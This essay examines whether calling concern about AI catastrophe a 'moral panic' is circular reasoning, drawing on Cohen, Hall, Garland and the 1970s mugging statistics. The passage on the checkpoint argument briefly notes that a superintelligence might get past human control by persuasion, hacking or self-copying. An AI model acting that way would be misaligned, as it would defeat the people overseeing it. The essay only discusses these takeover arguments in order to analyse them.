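# Is concern about AI disproportionate? Moral panic theory and the problem of circularity

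## What moral panic theory says about excessive reactions

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm about a supposed threat to a society's values or interests, and observers usually judge the alarm to be out of proportion to the danger. British sociologists began using the term in the late 1960s while studying how newspapers, courts and police responded to drug-taking and rebellious youth. Journalists and politicians soon took it up. Researchers have since applied it to reactions against AIDS, immigration, street crime, child abuse and violent films, and in the past few years some writers have applied it to artificial intelligence. Whether they are right depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and informed people disagree enormously about that.

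### From seaside scuffles to "mugging"

Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) was the first extended treatment of the term. Its subject was the Mods and Rockers, two loose groups of British teenagers who differed in dress and in whether they preferred scooters or motorbikes. Over the Easter weekend of 1964, young people at the small resort of Clacton scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police arrested 97 people and charged 24, only about a tenth of them with offences involving violence. The local authority put the damage at £513. Every national newspaper except *The Times* ran a leading report on the events, under headlines such as "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". A few days later, an assistant editor at the *Daily Mirror* conceded that the press had overdone it a little. By then reporters were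 asking youths where they would strike next, and people were starting to see fur-collared anoraks as a sign of delinquency. Police, magistrates and politicians reacted more to this picture than to the damage itself. Cohen called the villains in such a picture "folk devils".

Calling the reaction to Clacton a moral panic doesn't imply that the trouble there was imaginary. In *Moral panics as cultural politics*, his introduction to the book's third edition, Cohen (2002) says explicitly that something can happen, and matter, and still set off a moral panic. The label does assume exaggeration, and Cohen separated two forms of it. People may exaggerate a problem relative to better evidence about that same problem, or relative to other, more serious problems. One form can occur without the other. For example, a newspaper might describe a danger accurately and still give it the space that a worse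 danger deserves.

Cohen also saw that "reaction" could mean either what people did about the Mods and Rockers or merely what they thought of them, so he looked separately at responses on the spot, the organised response of the authorities, and the mass media. Judging whether a reaction is excessive requires similar distinctions, because what people feel, say, spend and enact in response to a threat can differ greatly in size. For example, a terrified public may spend almost nothing, and legislators may pass a harsh law while fairly calm.

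The field's next classic, *Policing the Crisis* (Hall, Critcher, Jefferson and colleagues, 1978), made the comparison between reaction and danger part of the definition of a moral panic. It examined the British alarm of 1972 and 1973 over "mugging", a word the press had borrowed from the United States for street robbery. Hall and colleagues wrote that a moral panic is beginning when the official reaction is "out of all proportion to the actual threat offered", when police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors all describe the threat in nearly the same terms, and when the media stress novelty and sudden increases beyond what a "sober, realistic appraisal" could sustain. Anyone using this definition has to assess the actual threat. Hall and colleagues did so from crime statistics, though the criminologist P. J. Waddington later disputed their reading of the figures.

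### Five features, one comparison

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda published the standard five-item checklist in 1994. Critcher, one of the researchers on the mugging study, reviewed the field in *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) and explained the items roughly as follows.

- Concern: people worry more than they did about the conduct of some group and its consequences. Opinion polls, press coverage and lobbying give a measure of this.
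- Hostility: people come to regard the group as an enemy of respectable society, and so turn its members into folk devils.
- Consensus: across society, or at least within some sizeable part of it, people agree that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing.
- Disproportionality: public concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and dies down just as fast.

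An observer could establish concern, hostility, consensus and volatility while knowing nothing about the danger. Suppose that the residents of two towns come to believe that the owner of the local well is selling them poisoned water. In both towns, the same share of residents tell a pollster that they are afraid, an equally angry crowd gathers at the owner's gate, the council votes by the same margin to close the well, and everybody moves on within a month. The water is full of arsenic in the first town and clean in the second. A sociologist would want to call only the second episode a moral panic, but would have to test the water to tell the two apart, because the polls, the headline counts and how long each episode lasted would be the same.

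Consensus also describes people's reactions. Its definition mentions the threat but requires only that people agree the threat is real, which they can do whether or not it is. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, argues that the five features leave out two that were essential for Cohen: the moral soul-searching that accompanies these episodes, and the tendency to treat the offending conduct as a symptom of wider decay. Adding these to the list would not help, because they also describe the people who are alarmed, and an observer could record both without knowing how much danger there was.

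Under the disproportionality criterion, a reaction counts as a moral panic only if it exceeds the actual threat, which is separate from the reaction itself. Applying the criterion requires an estimate of the threat's size, calculated as the likelihood of the harm multiplied by its severity. Goode and Ben-Yehuda treated this criterion as more important than the others. As Critcher notes, they wrote in 1994 that the whole concept "rests on disproportionality".

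In the second edition of *Moral Panics*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) call a moral panic a scare, a word they say implies more concern, fear or hostility than the actual threat justifies. Their examples include both imaginary threats and exaggerated ones. The evidence indicates that stories of day care workers abusing and murdering children in satanic rituals were unfounded. Methamphetamine is harmful by any informed account, but news reports also claimed that trying it produced "instant addiction". An observer can call the alarm over satanic rituals excessive after establishing that they did not take place, but judging the alarm over methamphetamine requires knowing how harmful the drug is, which is much harder. Goode and Ben-Yehuda partly address this difficulty by offering some visible signs of exaggeration, such as invented figures. They also concede that the evidence on whether a response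 is proportional is controversial, and that members of different social groups weigh it by different standards.

### Why the label deflates

Garland remarks that the term "moral panic" almost always comes from outside observers. The people taking part do not believe they are in one and would normally reject the description.

The label "moral panic" can deflate an alarm because it includes disproportionality, the criterion that the concern exceeds the danger. A campaigner against a new technology can agree that she is concerned, that she is angry with the companies that make it, that many others feel as she does, and even that the whole movement sprang up in a year. Admitting this doesn't weaken her case, since it would be equally true of a movement against a real and terrible danger. But she can't agree that her concern exceeds the danger and then carry on as before, because she would be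 accepting a reason to worry less. If "moral panic" meant only a sudden, angry and widespread concern, the label would give nobody a reason to calm down.

In Garland's account, the deflation originally had two parts. The young sociologists of the 1960s told respectable society that the problem was much smaller than it supposed, and that the drug-takers and teenagers were doing nothing wrong, so it should stop moralising. The second claim works well enough for soft drugs and odd clothes, but it has little use where practically everyone would regard the feared outcome as terrible. In those cases, the charge of panic has to rest on the first claim alone.

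Garland recounts a change of mind by the historian Philip Jenkins that shows how closely the label "moral panic" follows the estimate of danger. Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to write another to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet. He expected such material to be rare, but he found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and ended up trying to raise public concern instead of lowering it. He changed his mind because of what he learned about the problem, not because he found the public calmer or the newspapers more careful than he had thought.

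Sociologists have sometimes hesitated to call a reaction a moral panic when the size of the danger was unknown. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist asked several specialists in moral panics, including Goode, whether the American response was one. They declined to say it was, though they noted that it matched the model in most respects. Garland attributes this mainly to tact, since nobody wanted to seem to be debunking the threat after so many deaths. But he grants that uncertainty also contributed, because no one could say at the time how likely further attacks were.

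A reaction can also be too weak. Garland places moral panic at one end of a range of responses and denial, the failure to react to something grave, at the other. He observes that the sociology of these reactions has no established category for a proportionate response, although anyone who calls a reaction excessive must have some idea of what a proportionate one would be.

### What concern about AI covers

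"AI concern" can refer to very different worries. One is that advanced systems could escape human control and cause an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss. Another is misuse, where a system does what a fraudster, a hacker or somebody trying to build a weapon asks. Many people worry mainly about their jobs. Others object to existing harms, such as surveillance. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes protests with placards showing killer robots, security cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. The paper reports that the strain of data centres on local electricity and water supplies has led cities, states and whole countries to pause construction. It also mentions fears that companion chatbots will leave people more isolated.

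These concerns need to be judged separately. A person may worry too much about one and too little about another, and a poll that finds the public "worried about AI" does not show which concerns people have in mind.

Luccioni and LaCroix hold that a moral panic about AI is under way. They call existential risk (the threat of extinction or permanent ruin) "inflated", but they treat the harms that existing systems cause as real and many of the anxieties behind the protests as justified. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, an ethics paper from 2024, likewise gives the extinction of humanity by an armed, autonomous AI as an example of a danger that people overestimate. But some of the most respected researchers in the field have warned of such an outcome, as Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge, and thousands of people have signed open letters calling for a pause or a stop to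 AI development.

The size of the threat is most disputed when the threat is an AI catastrophe. A town that objects to a data centre can measure how much electricity it uses, and economists can at least look for lost jobs in the employment figures, even if they disagree about the cause. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there is no comparable record to check. Few people dispute how bad extinction would be, so nearly all of the disagreement is about how likely it is, and estimates can differ enormously. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-ten chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. A one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000, and a response that looks hysterical on that estimate would look negligent on the first.

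Moral panic theory may not apply to fear of an AI catastrophe. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, in *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, distinguish moral threats from material ones, and Garland notes that alarm about global warming or nuclear accidents mostly concerns physical hazards, whereas a moral panic involves disapproval of somebody's conduct. Cohen kept "mad cow" disease off his list of moral panics for the same reason. On a strict reading, fear of an AI catastrophe could be excessive without being a *moral* panic. However, Garland warns against separating the two kinds of threat too firmly, because arguments about physical risk often become arguments about how people ought to live. Even if the term does not fit, a writer who dismisses the fear of extinction as a panic is mainly claiming that it is excessive, and that claim still needs an answer.

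Cohen had already described a general form of the objection to that charge in 2002. Critics of moral panic research, he wrote, want to know why sociologists assume that a reaction is excessive, and what entitles them to think that their own view of the danger is correct. Applied to AI catastrophe, the objection is that the argument is circular, or begs the question, because nobody would accept one of its premises without already accepting its conclusion. Concern about AI catastrophe counts as a moral panic only if it exceeds the danger, but the worried and the unworried disagree about how large the danger is. Anyone who calls the concern a panic to prove that the danger is small has therefore already assumed that it is small.

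## When calling a reaction excessive assumes the conclusion

The charge of circularity is easier to judge with the argument written out. Few people would put it so baldly, but anyone who feels reassured on hearing that the fear of AI is "just a panic" has reasoned roughly like this:

1. A panic is a reaction larger than the threat that provokes it.
2. Concern about an AI catastrophe is a panic.
3. So the threat of an AI catastrophe is smaller than people fear.

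The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Premise 1 is only the disproportionality criterion, so whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 2. When we substitute the definition of a panic, premise 2 becomes the claim that concern about an AI catastrophe is larger than the threat of one, which restates the conclusion. Anyone who had checked premise 2 by comparing the fear with the threat would already know whether the conclusion was true and wouldn't need the argument.

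Even the argument's validity depends on "reaction" keeping one meaning throughout. Suppose the public judges the chance of a catastrophe correctly, but the legislature passes a ban that costs far more than it could save. An observer might fairly call the ban a panicked reaction, but it wouldn't follow that the threat is smaller than people fear, because their fear was accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* describes this kind of shift between two meanings of a term as equivocation.

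### Circular or merely valid

A defender of the argument could answer that every valid argument has its conclusion somewhere in its premises. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, facing a charge of this sort, joked that he seemed to stand accused of "affirming the antecedent", which is the valid step from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B". Fischer and Pendergraft (2013), in *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?*, retell the joke for its fair point that a critic who calls an argument circular has to find something wrong with it besides its validity.

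Most philosophers who write about begging the question look for the fault in what the arguer knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Harvey Siegel and John Biro, who hold that an argument should take people from what they already know to what they don't. It can do this only if they can know the premises without first knowing the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that all the members of a committee went to Eton, that Fortesque is a member, and that Fortesque therefore went to Eton. The argument begs the question if the only way to establish the first premise is to look up every member's schooling, including Fortesque's. But the same argument is a good one if we can establish that premise from a bylaw that admits only people who went to Eton.

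Another of the encyclopedia's examples is closer to moral panic. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder or justified killing. Someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder assumes the disputed point. Likewise, a writer who calls a disputed reaction a "panic" assumes that the reaction is excessive.

Fischer and Pendergraft think the common test for circularity, whether anybody would accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion, is slightly wrong because it makes a question about evidence depend on psychology. They ask instead whether the arguer has any reason for the premise that is independent of the conclusion. Their version suits this case better. Someone sick of gloomy headlines might agree that AI concern is a panic without having any view about how dangerous AI is. The argument would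 then pass the common test, even though irritation is not a reason to believe the premise or the conclusion.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's account also applies to people who are much better informed. According to Ritola's *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (2009), Sinnott-Armstrong holds that an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on believing the conclusion, or on the arguer's reason for believing it. An engineer who has studied AI systems for years might conclude that they are very unlikely to escape human control, call the public's fear a panic, and then offer the panic as a reason to think the threat is small. She may be right about the threat, but her premise rests on the same engineering evidence as her conclusion, so a listener who wants to be persuaded should ask her about that evidence.

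A reader who knows nothing about AI may hear from a sociologist she trusts that the fear is a panic, and conclude that AI is fairly safe. Sgaravatti, in *Petitio Principii*, makes circularity relative to the evidence a person has. On that view her reasoning may not be circular, because her evidence is the sociologist's word. But the sociologist needs evidence too. Ritola discusses a loan applicant who gives a bank manager a Mrs. Smith as a reference. When the manager objects that she doesn't know Mrs. Smith, the applicant assures her that Mrs. Smith can be trusted. If the sociologist believes that AI is fairly safe only because so many people seem to be panicking about it, the reader has no more reason to accept that conclusion than the manager has to trust the applicant.

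Circularity can also depend on the audience. Douglas Walton, who applied his method to more than a hundred case studies of circular argument, treated the fault as one that arises when an arguer trying to persuade someone asks them to grant something he ought to argue for. "It's a panic" is harmless shorthand among people who already think AI is fairly safe, but a speaker who says it to somebody worried about extinction is asking her to concede the whole dispute before it starts.

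### Three uses of the label

People who call AI concern a panic may be stating a judgment, offering evidence, or explaining why others are afraid, and only some of these uses are circular.

Calling fear of AI excessive is a verdict rather than an assumption when the critic first investigates AI itself, estimates the threat, and finds that the fear exceeds it. Her estimate could still be badly wrong, but her opponents can see its basis and dispute it. Philip Jenkins worked in this order when he investigated child pornography on the internet, which allowed him to discover that he had been mistaken.

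People use the term "moral panic" circularly when they treat the label itself as evidence that the threat is small. Something like this happened in British criminology in the 1970s. Garland recounts that many criminologists found the idea of moral panic so appealing that it became a way to dismiss claims that crime was really rising, or that the public had reason to feel insecure. Recorded crime kept rising, and conservatives ridiculed the criminologists as out of touch. Eventually a group of left-wing criminologists, led by Jock Young, called on their colleagues to "take crime seriously". Young may have been the first person to use the phrase "moral panic" in print. Crime records have their own faults, but criminologists needed something of that kind to find out whether crime was rising, because they could not learn it by calling the public's reaction a panic.

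The label can also serve as an explanation. Garland points out that an analyst who calls a reaction a panic is claiming both that people are mistaken and that their outburst is a symptom of some deeper conflict or anxiety. Such diagnoses are often poorly supported. Garland cites the sociologist Paul Rock's complaint that much of this work never shows that the deeper anxieties exist, or that they caused the reaction. But even a well-supported diagnosis would not change the size of the danger.

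C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining a belief instead of refuting it. In his 1940s essay of that title, he imagined a five-year-old, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he didn't need to refute an opponent, and could simply assume the opponent was wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected that you have to show that a man is wrong before you explain why he is wrong. If a man thinks he has a large balance at the bank, you have to go through the accounts to find out whether this is wishful thinking, because studying his state of mind won't tell you. Philosophers call the more general error, judging a belief true or false by where it came from, the genetic fallacy.

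Explanations of this kind are common in arguments about AI. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, suggest that some companies emphasize the danger because fear makes their products seem powerful. That may well be true, but a firm can profit from saying something true, just as a factory owner's study can correctly find that his pollution is within the legal limit, even though he wanted that result.

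The origin of a belief does matter when the belief rests on somebody's word. If an executive would warn of catastrophe whether or not he thought one was likely, his warning isn't evidence of danger. Anyone who was worried only because of him has lost their reason to worry, but they haven't gained a reason to think that AI is safe. If he also gave arguments, somebody still has to answer them.

### The same gap in "threat inflation"

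Writers who avoid the word "panic" often speak of "threat inflation" instead. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, calls it the rhetorical device most crucial to technopanics, his term for moral panics about a technology. He takes his definition from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who were writing about foreign policy and defined threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify".

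This definition combines a claim about motives with a claim about size. Memos showing that a government set out to frighten its voters would establish the motive but not the inflation, since the danger might be as bad as the government said. To establish inflation, an investigator needs the result of the disinterested analysis, which is an estimate of the threat. The word "disinterested" specifies who should do the analysis, but not what they would find. Two researchers with nothing to gain from either answer could still differ a thousandfold over the chance of an AI catastrophe. So a critic who says that the AI threat has been inflated needs the same missing estimate as one who says that AI concern is a panic.

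Thierer is more persuasive when he argues about a danger directly. He borrows Walton's general scheme for appeals to fear, in which the speaker describes a frightening situation, claims that some action will cause it, and concludes that people shouldn't take that action. He applies the scheme to the argument that violent films and games make children violent. He objects that researchers sharply disagree about whether watching violence causes real violence, that a violent child's family and mental state also matter, and that children react to the same film in different ways. These objections all concern the size of the threat, and would weaken the warning even if everyone who gave it were sincere.

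Thierer also treats appeals of this kind as fallacies or myths. But the scheme itself can't be at fault, because "There is arsenic in that well, and if you drink from it you will be poisoned, so don't drink from it" follows the same steps and is good advice if the arsenic is there.

### Attempts to rescue the charge

A critic of AI concern might say that he doesn't have to estimate anything, because the burden of proof lies with whoever raises the alarm. This is partly right. A campaigner who wants governments to halt an industry owes them reasons, and it isn't enough to say that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. If her reasons are poor, her listeners may decline to believe her.

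Declining to believe that a danger is large is different from asserting that it is small. Someone who tells a campaigner she is panicking is claiming that the threat is smaller than her fear, which goes further than saying she hasn't convinced him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's rules for reasonable discussion, under which anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if asked. That rule applies to him as well as to the campaigner. If his only defence is that she has failed to prove her case, he commits the fallacy of appealing to ignorance, which is to infer that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. How much caution an unproven danger deserves is a separate question, and depends on what people would have to give up to be cautious.

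A critic can also avoid the circularity by using "panic" neutrally, to mean any sudden, widespread and agitated alarm. Garland reports that Cohen himself wrote of stirring up "good" moral panics, about things that deserve more outrage than they get. Garland thinks "panic" is the wrong word for this because it implies overreaction, and he suggests Durkheim's phrase "passionate outrage" instead. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used "panic" much as Cohen did when he urged people to panic about AI. An observer can establish that AI concern is a panic in this neutral sense without knowing anything about AI, but that doesn't show that the concern is excessive. A writer who establishes a panic in the neutral sense and then expects readers to calm down has switched between two meanings of the word.

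Even if "panic" means only sudden alarm, without implying that the alarm is excessive, a panic could still be evidence that a threat is small. This would be true if small threats were more likely than large ones to be accompanied by sudden alarm. If they were twice as likely, observing such alarm would double the odds that the threat is small. If they were equally likely, it would leave the odds unchanged. This argument would not be circular, but its strength would depend entirely on the record of past alarms.

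The most promising way to avoid the circularity is to criticise people's reasoning instead of comparing the size of their fear with the size of the danger. A man who runs out of his house because his horoscope warned him of fire is irrational, but his fear is proportionate if the house happens to be burning down. Similarly, a critic can fault somebody for fearing AI because of a film about killer robots without estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. This criticism is often fair and isn't circular, but it doesn't show that the person is too afraid. To show that, the critic has to assess the danger itself.

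### Denial has the same problem

People who worry about AI have their own dismissive words for their opponents, such as "denial" and "complacency". These words also presuppose the size of the threat, because a reaction counts as denial only if it is smaller than the threat warrants. Arguing that calm about AI is denial, and that the threat must therefore be larger than calm people suppose, begs the question just as the original argument did.

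Garland describes three forms of denial that Cohen identified in how governments respond to accusations of atrocity. Officials may say that nothing happened, that what happened isn't what it looks like, or that it wasn't really bad and can be justified. An investigator can show that an official is in denial by finding evidence of what happened. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, which hasn't happened, so a person who accuses others of denying the danger first has to argue that the danger is real.

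Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. In a 2023 *Time* essay, he warned against "Don't Look Up" thinking about AI, a reference to a film in which people refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. The comparison is apt if AI poses a similar threat. Tegmark's reason for thinking it does is that a very capable system might pursue goals that conflict with ours. A sceptic should answer that reason rather than the comparison.

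People who worry about AI can also commit what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, which is assuming that opponents are wrong and then explaining why they hold their view. They can say that the unworried are calm because they own shares in AI companies or can't bear to think about extinction. That may be true of some of them, but it wouldn't make the danger any larger.

Showing that "it's a panic, so the threat is small" is a circular argument removes one reason for thinking the threat is small, but the threat may still be small. Similarly, proving that the fear is excessive would not show that people could relax. If people put the chance of extinction at one in two and the right figure was one in ten, they would be overestimating it fivefold, but it would still be among the worst dangers anyone has ever faced.

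### Arguments that avoid the circle

Critics of AI existential risk don't need the argument from panic, and some of their most popular arguments don't use it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) gathered objections from interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, and reconstructed three of the most common as explicit premises and conclusions. None of the three relies on the claim that people are panicking to show that the danger is small. The list isn't meant to be complete, so other critics may still argue that way.

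The Distraction Argument holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing. Its proponents say such talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. They note, for instance, that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. As they reconstruct it, the argument concludes only that such talk distracts. A critic who also claims that extinction gets *too much* attention has to compare the size of the extinction threat with the size of present harms, which requires an estimate of the threat.

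Another of the three, the Argument from Human Frailty, is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through familiar human failings such as carelessness and malice. Its proponents conclude that because society already has good reason to reduce these failings, it has little need to spend much on AI takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as a failing, the claim is trivially true of any technology. They add that researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. The dispute is about how to spend money on the danger, and either side could be right whether the danger is large or small.

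The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument comes closest to what a critic needs, because it gives a reason to think a catastrophe unlikely. On this argument, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people in virtually every domain) might one day exist and have goals that conflict with ours. But for it to cause a catastrophe, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. These claims are about machines and industry, so whether they are true doesn't depend on how frightened anybody is.

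Swoboda and colleagues answer them on the same terms. They argue that people might not recognise a dangerous system until they had built it, and that competing companies might refuse to hold back. No leading AI company, they point out, joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Uuk works at that institute, which is a reason to read the paper carefully but not to reject it. They also argue that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints by persuading people, hacking or copying itself. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts that such a system might exist. But a system defined as better than people at persuasion and planning is dangerous partly by definition, much as a panic is excessive by definition, and a sceptic can still ask how likely anyone is to build one.

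## Comparing a reaction with recorded harm

A threat is easiest to estimate when the harm has gone on for years and someone has counted it. British police had recorded robberies for decades when the alarm over "mugging" began in 1972, so Hall and colleagues could compare the reaction with the figures, and they judged it out of all proportion. Critics later disputed their reading of the figures, and some also denied that anyone could make such a comparison.

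### The mugging figures

On 15 August 1972, somebody stabbed Arthur Hills, an elderly widower, to death near Waterloo Station in London as he came home from the theatre. A police officer called it "a mugging gone wrong", and the *Daily Mirror* wrote of "a frightening new strain of crime". Over the following months, judges began sending teenagers to prison for three years for robberies involving some force, and many of the judges admitted that such sentences were unprecedented. Police forces set up special squads. In a *Daily Mail* poll that November, 90 per cent of respondents wanted tougher punishments. The next March, a court sentenced one youth to twenty years' detention and two others to ten years each for robbing and badly injuring a man in Handsworth, a district of Birmingham.

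These measures rested on a belief that violent crime was rising as never before. *Policing the Crisis* tests that belief. Mugging was not an offence in law, so Hall and colleagues used the nearest police category, "robbery or assault with intent to rob". They divided the total rise in each period by the number of years. These offences rose by 354 per cent between 1955 and 1965, an average of 35.4 per cent a year, and by about 98 per cent between 1965 and 1972, an average of 14 per cent a year. The figure that newspapers quoted most, a 129 per cent rise in London muggings between 1968 and 1972, averaged 32 per cent a year. Hall and colleagues concluded that things were no worse in 1972 than between 1955 and 1965, and perhaps slightly better, so the crime figures could not explain the severity of the reaction.

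P. J. Waddington attacked this reasoning in *Mugging as a moral panic* (1986), arguing that Hall and colleagues had confused rates of change with increments of change, and that the evidence showed the crime problem had become dramatically worse. A percentage rise depends on the number it starts from. If robberies go from 100 to 200 in one year and from 200 to 350 in the next, the growth rate falls from 100 to 75 per cent even though the yearly increase rises from 100 robberies to 150. The figures in *Policing the Crisis* also show larger yearly increases, which are hard to see when given as percentages. For every 100 robberies in 1955 there were 454 in 1965 and about 900 in 1972, so the average yearly increase rose from about 35 to about 64.

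The yearly averages also ignore compounding, because they divide the total rise by the number of years. This overstates growth, especially when the total rise is large. A town that doubles in size over ten years has grown by about 7 per cent a year, not 10.

| | Total rise | Simple yearly average | Yearly rise with compounding | Robberies added each year, per 100 in 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robberies, 1955–65 | 354% | 35% | 16% | 35 |
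| Robberies, 1965–72 | 98% | 14% | 10% | 64 |
| London muggings, 1968–72 | 129% | 32% | 23% | – |

With compounding, the growth in robberies still slows after 1965, but much less than the simple averages suggest. Hall and colleagues thought that London muggings had risen a little more slowly than robberies did between 1955 and 1965, but the compound growth rate for muggings was higher.

Newspapers and politicians had justified the reaction with simple percentage rises. Hall and colleagues wanted to show that similar rises had happened before, not to build a better measure of crime. They also warned readers that their starting point, 1955, was a low base because crime had fallen between 1949 and 1954, and they accepted another researcher's demonstration that a longer period, from 1948 to 1968, gives substantially smaller increases. This supports Waddington's argument more than theirs, because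 weaker earlier growth makes the later growth look more unusual.

Both readings depend on figures that may not be comparable. The Home Secretary, Reginald Maudling, told MPs that the Theft Act of 1968 had changed the basis of the robbery figures, so those for 1969 onwards could not be compared directly with earlier ones (Hansard, 1972). The period from 1965 to 1972 includes years on both sides of that change. The London mugging figure is even less reliable. The Open University's *Mugging and the media* explains that nobody published a figure for muggings until 1972, and that the series then went back to 1968, before the police had used the category. Hall and colleagues tried every combination of the published robbery figures they could think of but could not reproduce the mugging figure.

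A bigger problem with arguing about growth is that the size of a threat depends on how much harm there is, which growth alone doesn't show. The Metropolitan Police counted 1,977 muggings in 1975. Working back through the yearly changes gives roughly 1,500 in 1972 and fewer than 700 in 1968. The 129 per cent rise therefore took London, a city of more than seven million people, from about two muggings a day to about four. Someone might consider four a day intolerable or surprisingly few, and would have the same reason to think so if the number had not changed for a century. If robbery had grown just as fast around 1960 without an outcry, that would show only that the public reacted differently to two similar rises, not whether it overreacted in 1972 or was too calm in 1960.

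### What a proportionate reaction would have been

Waddington also complained that Hall and colleagues had no criterion of proportion. They contrasted a moral panic with a "sober, realistic appraisal", but never worked out how much concern a sober person would have felt about muggings, or how long a sentence a realistic judge would have passed. Waddington wrote that without such a standard, calling something a moral panic is "no more than a value judgment" (quoted in Hamilton, *Moral panic revisited*), because the speaker is only reporting that the problem doesn't seem serious enough to him to justify the reaction.

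Waddington explored the difficulty using racial attacks, an awkward example for sociologists who had dismissed alarm about mugging but were unlikely to dismiss alarm about racist violence. If racist assaults in a city rose from two a day to four and newspapers demanded heavy sentences, a sociologist who called this outcry overdue but the one over mugging a panic would have to identify a difference between the two harms. There may well be one, since a racist attack also frightens everybody who shares the victim's background. But a count of assaults would not show that difference, so the sociologist would have to argue for it.

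Hamilton replies that the charge of moral panic can rest on evidence. A researcher can compare the reaction to one problem with the reaction to another that does similar harm, or compare crime in one country with crime in another. Such comparisons don't always support the charge. Hamilton quotes Jock Young's rebuke to two criminologists who had described American concern about crime as a moral panic. Young pointed out that Los Angeles, with 3.5 million people, had more homicides than England and Wales, with over fifty million, which to him made American concern look entirely reasonable. The comparison is a good reason to expect Americans to worry more than the British do, but it doesn't establish how much either ought to worry.

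Sentences are easier to assess than worry, because judges pass them for stated purposes. The long sentences for mugging were meant partly as a deterrent. According to *Policing the Crisis*, two Home Office researchers, Baxter and Nuttall, examined whether the Handsworth sentences reduced the number of robberies reported to the police, and did not find the expected effect in any of the police areas they studied. If twenty years' detention deters no more robbers than three years would, the extra seventeen years are excessive as a deterrent, however dangerous robbery is. A judge could still defend them on other grounds, such as that the offender deserved them or could not rob anyone while locked up. The finding also doesn't show whether the public was too frightened.

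### Harm and concern without a common unit

In 2002 Cornwell and Linders called for sociologists to stop relying on disproportionality altogether, because its difficulties made it "virtually useless as an analytic guiding light". *Moral panics and disproportionality* (Goode, 2008) describes such critics' central complaint as being that the concept compares things with no common measure. Harm is measured in robberies counted by police, whereas concern is measured in headlines, poll answers and years of imprisonment. No number of headlines equals four robberies a day, so it seems meaningless to say that the headlines exceeded the robberies.

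This objection is sound for some kinds of reaction but not for others. A belief about the size of a danger can be measured in the same units as the danger. Sir Robert Mark, London's police chief during the mugging alarm, assumed that juries acquitted about half of the defendants who pleaded not guilty. Hall and colleagues cite against him a study of one London law firm's records from 1964 to 1973, which put the share at about 31 per cent. The firm's clients may not have been typical, but both figures are acquittal rates. Spending is harder to compare with harm because people have to agree on how much it is worth spending to prevent a robbery or a death, although governments regularly make such decisions. The objection is strongest against judgements about feelings, because there is no scale for working out how much dread is correct for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being robbed.

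A researcher can compare two reactions even without a common unit for reaction and harm. Suppose a newspaper prints 200 stories a year about a danger that kills 10 people, and 20 stories about a danger that kills 100. The first danger gets 20 stories per death and the second gets 0.2, a hundredfold difference. The researcher can calculate this without deciding how many stories a death deserves. Goode makes a looser comparison when he contrasts the outrage over LSD in the 1960s with the calm about alcohol. Such comparisons can establish exaggeration in Cohen's relative sense, where a problem gets more attention than a worse one, but not whether the newspaper should print less about the small danger or more about the large one.

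Goode also accuses the critics of contradicting themselves. They say that nobody can measure a reaction against a threat, then say that the reaction was a rational response to a real danger. "Logically, you cannot have it both ways," he writes. By his account, Cornwell and Linders did this when they called the reaction to LSD proportional. His objection applies less to Waddington, whose claim about the mugging figures, that crime had become worse, was about harm alone. A critic could also avoid the contradiction by arguing that proportion can't be measured, but that this reaction would count as proportionate on the measures sociologists themselves use. And even if the critics did contradict themselves, they could still be right about measurement.

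The demand for consistency also applies to sociologists who allege a panic. Hall and colleagues wrote that the published statistics made it "virtually impossible to tell" whether muggings had increased, and that the reaction was "quite at odds with the scale of the threat". The two statements are compatible, because someone can know roughly how common a crime is without knowing whether it has become more common. But Hall and colleagues based their argument almost entirely on whether muggings had increased, and never set out how common they were or how much harm they did. Their evidence does show that newspapers, police chiefs and ministers treated confused statistics as hard facts. That is a criticism of how those people reasoned, and it would hold even if muggings had been as bad as they feared.

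### Records that change with the alarm

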